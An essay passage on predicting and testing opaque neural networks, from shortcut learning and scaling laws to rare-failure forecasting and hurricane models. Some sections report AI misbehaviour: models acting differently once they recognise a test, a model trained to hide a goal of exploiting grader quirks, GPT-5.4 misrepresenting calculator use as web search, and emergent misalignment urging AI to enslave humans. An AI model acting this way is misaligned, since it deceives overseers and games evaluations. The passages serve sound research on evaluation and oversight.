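Suppose each network controls the light on a staircase with one switch at the top and one at the bottom. Each input is 1 if its switch is up and 0 if it is down, and the output is the brightness of the light. Both networks turn the light on when exactly one switch is up, so they could run for 20 years without behaving differently.

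Then an electrician replaces the switches with sliders, and someone sets both halfway. In network A, h1 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and h2 = ReLU(0) = 0, so the output is 1 and the light is fully on. In network B, both differences are zero, so the output is 0 and the light is off. Nothing in the 20-year record indicated that the two networks would differ at this setting.

More testing might help, but only if the tests are different enough. A cautious engineer might keep one slider fully up or fully down and move the other through every position.

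| x1 | x2 | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The networks always agree when at least one slider is at an end, so the engineer could run a million such tests without finding a difference. When both sliders are between the ends, the networks differ in brightness by twice the smaller of the two sliders' distances from their nearest ends. The difference is largest at (0.5, 0.5), where both distances are 0.5 and the difference is 1.

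Someone who reads the formulas can immediately find a test that separates the two networks. Network A depends only on the sum of the inputs, while network B depends only on how far apart they are. One such test is to move from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which changes the distance between the inputs but not their sum. An engineer who didn't know the formulas but tried random slider positions would almost certainly succeed on the first attempt. Understanding the networks helps find an informative test, but with only two inputs, random testing works just as well. An X-ray image has at least tens of thousands of inputs, so random combinations of pixels would mostly look like static and reveal little about how a network handles real patients.

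However, reading the formulas doesn't show which network is correct, because that depends on what the people using the stairs want when both sliders are halfway. The original requirement covered only switches.

### Asthma and pneumonia

A medical study from the mid-1990s compared several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics. About 10% of pneumonia patients die, according to slides by Rich Caruana (2017), a computer scientist who worked on the study's neural networks. The networks were the most accurate of the methods compared.

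A common measure of accuracy for such models is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one set of records, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77, according to Verma and Gill's summary for a university course. On another set, the gap was about 0.02.

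The researchers nevertheless decided not to use the network on patients. Another program, trained to produce readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real. Caruana explains that doctors considered these patients at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. The patients also tended to seek help earlier.

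Suppose that 15% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home, but only 5% die with intensive care. The records show the 5% rate, which is half the average for all patients. A model trained on these records will predict accurately as long as doctors keep treating asthmatic patients urgently. But if doctors use the model to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients sent home will lose the treatment that kept their death rate at 5%, and the rate will rise to 15%.

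London argues that the model is not biased. It correctly predicts deaths under standard practice, and the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care, which is a different question. London's solution is to use a model only for the exact decision it has been tested on. That would have protected the patients if someone had noticed that the two questions were different. The researchers in the study noticed because they could read a rule.

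They also missed similar problems for years. Caruana and colleagues later analysed the data with a generalized additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so a doctor can examine each input's effect separately. It showed that patients with chest pain or heart disease also appeared to be at lower risk. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that the old neural network had probably learned this too, but nobody knew at the time because the rule-learning program had found no such rules. He adds that the newer readable models appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems, and that doctors can edit curves that look wrong.

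The researchers in the pneumonia study needed to know both what rule the program had learned and how doctors treat people with asthma. A reader who knew nothing about hospitals might have taken the rule as a discovery that asthma protects against pneumonia. Sullivan makes the related argument that a lack of evidence connecting a model to the world, rather than the model's complexity, is often what limits our understanding of the world through the model.

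### X-rays that reveal their hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks that read chest X-rays work at hospitals that did not supply their training data. The study used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images.

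Because of this difference, a program could have achieved an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images without using any information about the lungs, simply by ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. The researchers also found that a network could identify an X-ray's source more than 99.9% of the time. It could use clues such as the metal markers that technicians place beside a patient to show left and right.

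A network trained on images from both sources scored 0.931 on new images from those sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. To check the cause, the researchers selected training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both sources, and the network then performed consistently in Indiana. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one source as at the other, the network's scores rose on new images from those sources but not on images from Indiana.

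Zech and colleagues discovered the failure by testing the network on X-rays from other hospitals, which supports London's emphasis on testing. Their explanation was still useful, because others can use it to predict where else the same failure will occur. The problem could affect a hospital with unusual X-ray markers but ordinary patients, or a network trained on combined data from a specialist hospital and a general one.

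### Underspecification

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, described the general problem that networks A and B illustrate and called it underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual tests but behave differently in use. The data and the tests don't determine which of these models the developer gets, so it may depend on chance.

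In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The networks had almost identical scores on ordinary photographs, but the spread in their scores was more than ten times as wide on pixelated versions. The researchers found similar differences among networks that detect eye disease when they tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

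D'Amour's experiments are a stronger challenge to reliability records than the factory example. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that was right until the world changed. In D'Amour's experiments, the networks already differed when they finished training, and the standard test couldn't detect the difference.

However, researchers may not need to understand a network to deal with this. D'Amour and colleagues revealed the differences with stress tests, which are designed around conditions a system may meet later. Researchers can also compare a network's results with those of independent methods. Astronomers who image black holes combine readings from radio telescopes around the world, but the readings are so sparse that many very different images fit them. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can use opaque networks to produce such images as long as other methods provide independent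 checks, and they see little need to make the networks interpretable when those checks are in place.

Stress tests and independent methods both depend on knowing what to check. Testing with pixelated photographs helps if someone expects pixelated photographs, and an independent method helps only if it does not fail in the same cases as the network.

### Whether explanations help people predict

If understanding a model is valuable because it improves predictions, people with an explanation of the model should predict its behavior better. Experiments testing this have had mixed results.

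In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw a model with two inputs and all of its numbers displayed, while others saw a model with more inputs or hidden workings. People with the simple, visible model were better at predicting its outputs. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, such as overpricing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted participants.

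The problem may extend to medicine. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that people using models that emphasise explanations seem less able to recognise and correct major errors, possibly because they become overconfident. By contrast, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' practical understanding of a black box and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Both could be right, because an explanation that usually matches the model will improve predictions of its usual behaviour but may also reassure people when it doesn't match.

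The type of explanation matters too. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five kinds by asking people to predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. Only one kind clearly improved predictions for data in tables, and another helped people predict how the output would change when the researchers altered an input. People's ratings of the explanations did not reliably show which ones helped, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that its reader can predict the model.

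Recent work on the internals of language models gives more reason for optimism. In the 2025 experiment that replaced a model's Texas features with California ones, researchers correctly predicted something the model had not done before. In 2026 Tigges and colleagues used short descriptions of neurons to write new text that would activate them, which also meant predicting how the neurons would respond to unfamiliar inputs. Both predictions were about particular parts of a model, and these are easier to make than predictions about how the whole model will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

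A 2025 experiment at Anthropic came closer to that harder task. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a goal it would not reveal, which was to get high scores by exploiting supposed quirks in the software that graded its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the goal. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

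This is good evidence that access helps people discover behaviour they didn't expect, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from understanding the network. The successful teams could also search the training data, where they found documents describing the quirks, but one of the successful approaches used features from inside the model.

### What remains of the premise

People can predict a system without understanding it if they have a record of how it behaves and future conditions are similar to those in the record. Without some understanding, they can't tell which differences in conditions matter. The people on the staircase had no reason to think that sliders would be different from switches, and the doctors had no reason to think that a prediction about deaths would fail once they acted on it. Both groups could find out by running new tests or by learning what the output depended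 on.

This version of the premise is harder to defend when a model can recognise a test, which is the case that worries Amodei and Shoshany. Conditions then change as soon as the test ends, and the model may behave differently, so more tests of the same kind won't help. Developers could try to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, or monitor the model after release, but monitoring may reveal a harmful action only after it has happened. Looking inside the model would be most valuable in this case, because it could warn people about behaviour the model has not yet shown.

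## How well the behaviour of neural networks has been predicted

Researchers have often predicted a neural network's average performance closely without looking inside it. They have also estimated, less precisely, how often a chatbot would misbehave in familiar ways. They have predicted less reliably when a model will gain a particular ability, whether it will answer a particular question correctly, and how bad its rarest failures will be. They have done worst at predicting behaviour that nobody had thought to ask about.

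### Average performance

A language model's loss measures how low a probability it gave, on average, to the words that actually came next. Loss falls as developers use more computing power for training, and it falls so regularly that a formula called a scaling law can describe it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used this one:

L(C) = a·C^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power, and a, b and c are numbers that researchers fit to small training runs. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. The loss approaches the last term, c, but never reaches it, because the next word in a text is never completely predictable.

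Suppose three training runs use 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computing power and end with losses of 3.5, 2.5 and 2.0. A floor of 1.5 fits these results, because the losses are then 2, 1 and 0.5 above it, halving with each hundredfold increase in computing power. From this pattern, a forecaster can predict that a run with 1,000,000 units will end 0.25 above the floor, at 1.75, without knowing what any of the weights do.

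OpenAI made a forecast like this shortly after it began training GPT-4. Using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, it very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models trained on particle physics data and then trained five larger ones, with up to 113 times as much computing power. The largest error in the predicted losses was 0.66%.

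Such forecasts become less reliable the further they extrapolate. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows how uncertainty about the exponent and the floor widens the range of likely losses. In the example above, if the third run had ended at 2.02 instead of 2.00, the best-fitting floor would have been about 1.58 and the forecast for the next run would have been 1.79, so an error of 0.02 in one measurement would have changed the forecast by 0.04.

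A scaling law can also be wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase a model's parameters much faster than its training data, but in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier conclusion led developers to train several large models on too little data. It attributes much of the trouble with small-scale forecasts to badly chosen training settings, such as the size of each gradient descent step. When the team tried only four combinations of settings for each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 256 they got an accurate one, even though the models they fitted it to had no more than 34 million parameters.

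### Particular abilities

Developers can't tell from a forecast of a model's loss what the model will be able to do. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating from the performance of smaller models isn't enough to predict such abilities.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these sudden jumps might be a mirage. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that measures such as exact match, which give no credit for a nearly correct answer, show sharp jumps, while the probabilities of individual tokens improve smoothly. For example, if an answer is ten tokens long, every token has to be right, and mistakes on different tokens are independent, then the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per token raised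 to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If each row is a larger model, accuracy per token rises steadily. But on a test of 100 questions, the two smallest models would most likely get nothing right, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly a few sizes later. A developer who had measured accuracy per token could have anticipated it.

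The jump is real for users, since a computer program with one wrong character may not run. Schaeffer's argument is about whether developers can predict the jump, and it works only if they can find a smoother measure that tracks the ability, which can be difficult. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises one of the smoother measures Schaeffer used, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always gives the first option a probability of 100% has an average score of 1.5, if the right answers are evenly spread. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model uses the question and both get a quarter of the answers right.

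*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) argues that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because they also depend on the probability that models give to wrong options. If the right option rises from 20% to 30% while a wrong one rises from 25% to 35%, the model gives the right option more probability but still chooses the wrong one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that performance on a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation, still jumps when a different measure is used.

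OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 provides evidence for both sides of the dispute. Before training finished, the company forecast the model's success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It used the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes more smoothly than the pass rate itself, and left out the 15 hardest problems. The forecasts were accurate for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. In another task, Hindsight Neglect, models judge whether a bet was wise when luck produced the opposite result. Performance on this task had been getting worse as models got larger, so extrapolation would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

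These successes and failures were not unusual. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how performance on particular tasks changes as loss falls. After a suitable transformation, the data closely fit a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Researchers have since improved their forecasts, still without interpreting the models. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give hints, such as the first 30% of a worked solution, to small models that would otherwise score close to zero. Accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get longer, and a longer hint has much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers fit one formula relating accuracy to model size and hint length, then use it to predict the score of a large model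 with no hints.

The best version of the method was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Using models with at most a thousandth of the computing power of the largest model in their family, it estimated that model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points, while an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. The large models already existed, so these were not forecasts of the future. The method also needs worked solutions, and the best version needed help from a stronger model that could see them.

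A model that predicts the behaviour of neural networks can itself be opaque. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict how other networks' accuracy would develop on 66 tasks. The network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula.

### Success on a single question

A score of 80% on a test doesn't show which questions the model will get wrong. To predict success on individual questions, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales written by people (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025). Most of the scales run from 0 to 5 or more and measure how much a question demands of an ability or area of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or natural science. The rest measure other features, such as how unusual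 the question is. The researchers also rated how hard each answer would be to guess.

They then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each model, they trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They compared the random forests with two predictors that used the text of the question. One was a fine-tuned language model, and the other used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words.

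The table gives two results for each predictor, averaged over the 15 models. The AUC, also used in the pneumonia studies, measures how well the predictor separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. If a predictor gives the model an 80% chance of answering each of a thousand questions correctly, and the model gets 760 right, the gap is 0.04.

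| What the predictor faces | Demand ratings: AUC (calibration error) | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.81 (0.03) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.74 (0.05) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.12) | 0.48 (0.11) |

All three predictors did well on familiar benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. On entirely new benchmarks, the word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. The demand ratings did best, probably because they describe what makes a question difficult and not just what it looks like. The researchers did not look inside any of the 15 models, so the better predictions came from a better understanding of the questions.

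An AUC of 0.75 still means that, given one question the model will get right and one it will get wrong, the predictor ranks them in the wrong order a quarter of the time. That may be good enough for deciding which of several chatbots should handle a request, but not for deciding whether to rely on a single answer about a medicine. Predictions for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, also worsened more than most, with the AUC falling from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge in the version *Nature* published in April 2026, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, that they had few good questions at the top of their scales. Newer models would need harder questions, and a predictor can't learn much about a model's failures if the model rarely fails.

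### How often a chatbot will misbehave

Developers also want to know how often a new model will do things they don't want, such as lying about which tools it used. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI uses. The company takes users' conversations with an older model and replaces the older model's last reply with one written by the new model. A separate AI model then counts the bad replies.

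OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests a method for predicting how often a model will misbehave. The team fixed its predictions for 20 types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 before looking at what happened after release. It also applied the method to earlier releases. The median error was 1.5-fold, so if the true figure was 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the method would typically predict 15 or about 7.

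The method was most useful for types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Where a comparison was possible, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. But many rates hardly changed between models, and for GPT-5.4 the method did about as well overall as assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

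One prediction was badly wrong. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, mainly because the test setup didn't reproduce the conditions in which the released model worked. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the test conditions had been perfectly realistic.

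Replaying real conversations also helps predict the behaviour of models that act differently when they recognise a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, which suggests that it could hardly tell the two apart. It classified nearly all the examples from traditional evaluations as tests.

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a chatbot answers a billion messages a day, behaviour that occurs once in a million messages will still occur about 1,000 times a day.

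### Extrapolating to the rarest failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate risks too rare to appear in a test. They estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, rather than only checking whether it does. This probability may be tiny but is rarely exactly zero. They then rank the prompts by this probability and look for a pattern among those ranked highest.

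Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The most dangerous has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tenth most dangerous has a 1 in 100 million chance. The number of zeros halves, from eight to four, as prompts become ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, the developer can estimate the chance of a harmful answer for prompts rarer than any in the test.

| How rare the prompt is | Its chance of producing a harmful answer | Source |
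| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A test that sampled one answer per prompt would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. Yet if people send the released model 100,000 similar prompts, the developer should expect one of them to have about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer.

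The researchers do the same with a straight line. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which in this example rises by the same amount each time prompts become ten times rarer. They then fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study rare floods, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many kinds of data but doesn't guarantee one.

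In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 test prompts to predict how likely a model was to give harmful instructions in response to the most dangerous of up to 90,000 prompts about making chemical or biological substances. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts' scores, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

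The forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the later ones. Even when they do, the forecasts may fail, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. If one prompt in 100 million has some unusual feature that makes a model comply with harmful requests, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, so the line will describe only the ordinary prompts. Ten billion real prompts, however, will contain about a hundred of the unusual ones. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest chance of a reply beginning with an offensive word for all 11 models they tested. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was more than 60 times too low.

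More tests of the same kind would not have helped, as with the sliders on the staircase. Statistics can extend a pattern to rarer cases of the same kind, but not to a kind of case missing from the data.

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model so that its most dangerous responses follow the straight line more closely, with a safeguard to discourage it from becoming riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold. The improvement on toxic prompts was much smaller.

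### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers can also measure how well people or machines understand neural networks by asking them to predict the results of experiments. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on 269 ideas for changing machine learning programs, such as adding a second model and averaging the two models' predictions. Each AI model received the program's code and current score and had to predict the new score.

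Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the five models, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. But its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the results, and this share differed widely between tasks. It was 94% on a task about toxic comments and 39% on one about dog breeds. All five models underestimated large changes.

Some of this error is unavoidable, because two training runs with different random numbers can give different results. *TasteVal* (2026) estimated how much by running each of 24 experiments nine times. On its scale, predicting that the next score will equal the best so far gives an error of 0.561, and random variation accounts for at least 0.211. Even a forecaster who understood the method perfectly would therefore have more than a third as much error.

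These forecasters knew what the experiment would measure, but some of the most important surprises about neural networks have been effects that nobody was measuring.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but in conversations unrelated to code it also wrote that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or attitudes. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

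The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. To check whether the insecure code itself was responsible, they trained another copy of the model on the same code, but with users requesting the flaws for a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the effect seemed to depend on the apparent intention behind the code.

Before publishing, the team showed researchers a list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results very surprising. Failing to predict these results is more serious than misestimating a rate, because a developer who fine-tuned a model on code would have had no reason to test its opinions about humanity.

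In June 2025 a team at OpenAI looked for an explanation inside the models, using a sparse autoencoder to find features that changed during this kind of fine-tuning. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. The method is similar to the experiment that replaced Texas with California, and the result supports the idea that the model had learned to play a type of character rather than only to write bad code.

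There is also some evidence that examining a model's internal activity can help predict its behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the evaluation questions before narrow fine-tuning, and could use it to predict differences in how aligned the answers would be afterwards. However, they already knew to expect misalignment and which questions to ask. No one has shown that the same methods would have revealed the effect before Betley's team came across it.

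## What testing can show about a system that cannot be read

People usually run tests because they can't predict the results. This counts against the opening claim of the third premise in the argument from opacity, that nobody can adequately test what nobody can predict. A tester needs a stated requirement, a way to tell whether each trial has met it, and enough trials of the right kind, none of which involves reading the system's workings. Joshua Kroll, who rejects the idea that software is inscrutable, argues that developers can validate a system without explaining its every step.

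### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes n tests and fails none. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because the tests may have missed the failures. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper bound, we look for the rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
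p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this result the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 1,000 trials |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |

A tester who sees 1,000 passes and no failures can be confident that the system fails less than once in 100 trials, but can't tell whether it fails once in 1,000 or once in a million. If one of the 1,000 trials fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 0.3% to about 0.47%.

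The formula doesn't depend on how the system works, so it is the same for a drug, a smoke alarm or a neural network. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If none of 3,000 patients had liver failure, the upper bound on the risk is one in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this bound can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because it depends only on the number of patients.

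### Failures too rare to test for

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the paper came out, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles.

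Even 275 million miles would give only an upper bound on the death rate. To estimate a death rate similar to human drivers' to within 20%, the developer would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common. By the rule of three, just under four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than human drivers'. A developer can therefore test a car's injury rate before release even when testing its death rate is impractical. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that nobody may be able to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the roads.

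This difficulty also affects ordinary software, as two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, showed in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose an aircraft's control program must fail no more than once in a billion hours. Under the rule of three, it would have to be tested for three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that just met a requirement ten times stricter would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average to appear.

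Engineers can read every line of such a program, so Butler and Finelli asked whether taking its structure into account would help. For example, three teams could write the program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Programmers seem to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Engineers would therefore have to test directly for failures that coincide, which takes as long as testing a single program.

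The premise is therefore true if "adequately test" means showing by trials alone that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours. But it is equally true of programs that people can read, so opacity is not the reason. For a looser requirement, such as "fewer than one error in 1,000 answers", a few thousand suitable trials may be enough for either kind of system.

### What makes a trial suitable

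The software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion and says it assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Both the system and its use often change. When a developer retrains a car's network, the new network has driven no miles, so the old record counts only to the extent that the two networks behave alike. A record from dry motorways is little evidence of how a car will drive in snow.

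The trials also have to be independent. If a car drives along the same empty street 1,000 times, those drives are closer to one trial than to 1,000. Similarly, a company that tests a chatbot with 1,000 rewordings of one question learns mostly about that question.

Finally, someone has to notice the failures. A crash is obvious, but an unnecessary operation, as in the factory example, may not be. Butler and Finelli also mention that checking whether a program's answer is right can take much longer than producing it.

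### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting meets these conditions unusually well, because forecasts can be checked within days. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and strength up to five days ahead. After the season, it measures how far each forecast was from the storm's actual path and does the same for the computer models its forecasters consult.

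Conventional weather models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, while AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, the National Hurricane Center tested AI models thoroughly before using them in its forecasts. It judged them by their errors while research into why they produce their answers was still under way.

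*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 2025 season, the first in which the Center used AI models in live forecasting. It gives the average errors for Atlantic storms' positions in nautical miles. The simple baseline uses only a storm's recent movement and the history of past storms.

| Hours ahead | 48 | 72 | 96 | 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
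| Google DeepMind's AI model | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Official forecast | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Main US physics-based model | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| Simple baseline | 191.0 | 293.5 | 377.2 | 428.8 |
| Number of forecasts | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

The Center expresses skill as the percentage by which a forecast reduces the baseline's error. At 72 hours, the AI model's skill was (293.5 − 66.5)/293.5, or 77%, compared with 72% for the official forecast.

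These forecasts are not independent. The 59 forecasts at 120 hours covered at most 11 named storms, and two forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share their errors. The official forecast's small lead at 120 hours could easily be luck. The AI model's lead at 72 hours is more convincing because the model also beat the official forecast at that range in the eastern Pacific.

Results from another season have since strengthened the evidence. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models initially forecast a path towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly forecast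 one towards the Florida Panhandle from the start. A single storm proves little, but the model's overall scores are good reason not to attribute this forecast to luck.

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced in August that the company was releasing the model openly, which also makes it easier for others to check the model's record.

The testing has also exposed failures. In 2025 an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storms' paths well, but its forecasts of their strength, which Lowry calls "absolutely atrocious", were worse than a simple forecast based on past storms. Someone who had tested only the paths would have had no reason to suspect this. The Centre's developers have since written a correction, which reduced the error to about a third of its original size when they tested it on the 2025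 storms.

Hurricane forecasters blend several models because individual ones can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next, Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center told AFP in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Specialists can decide how to blend them because they have other models and reports from aircraft to compare. Unlike many users of AI, they also don't face people trying to defeat their predictions.

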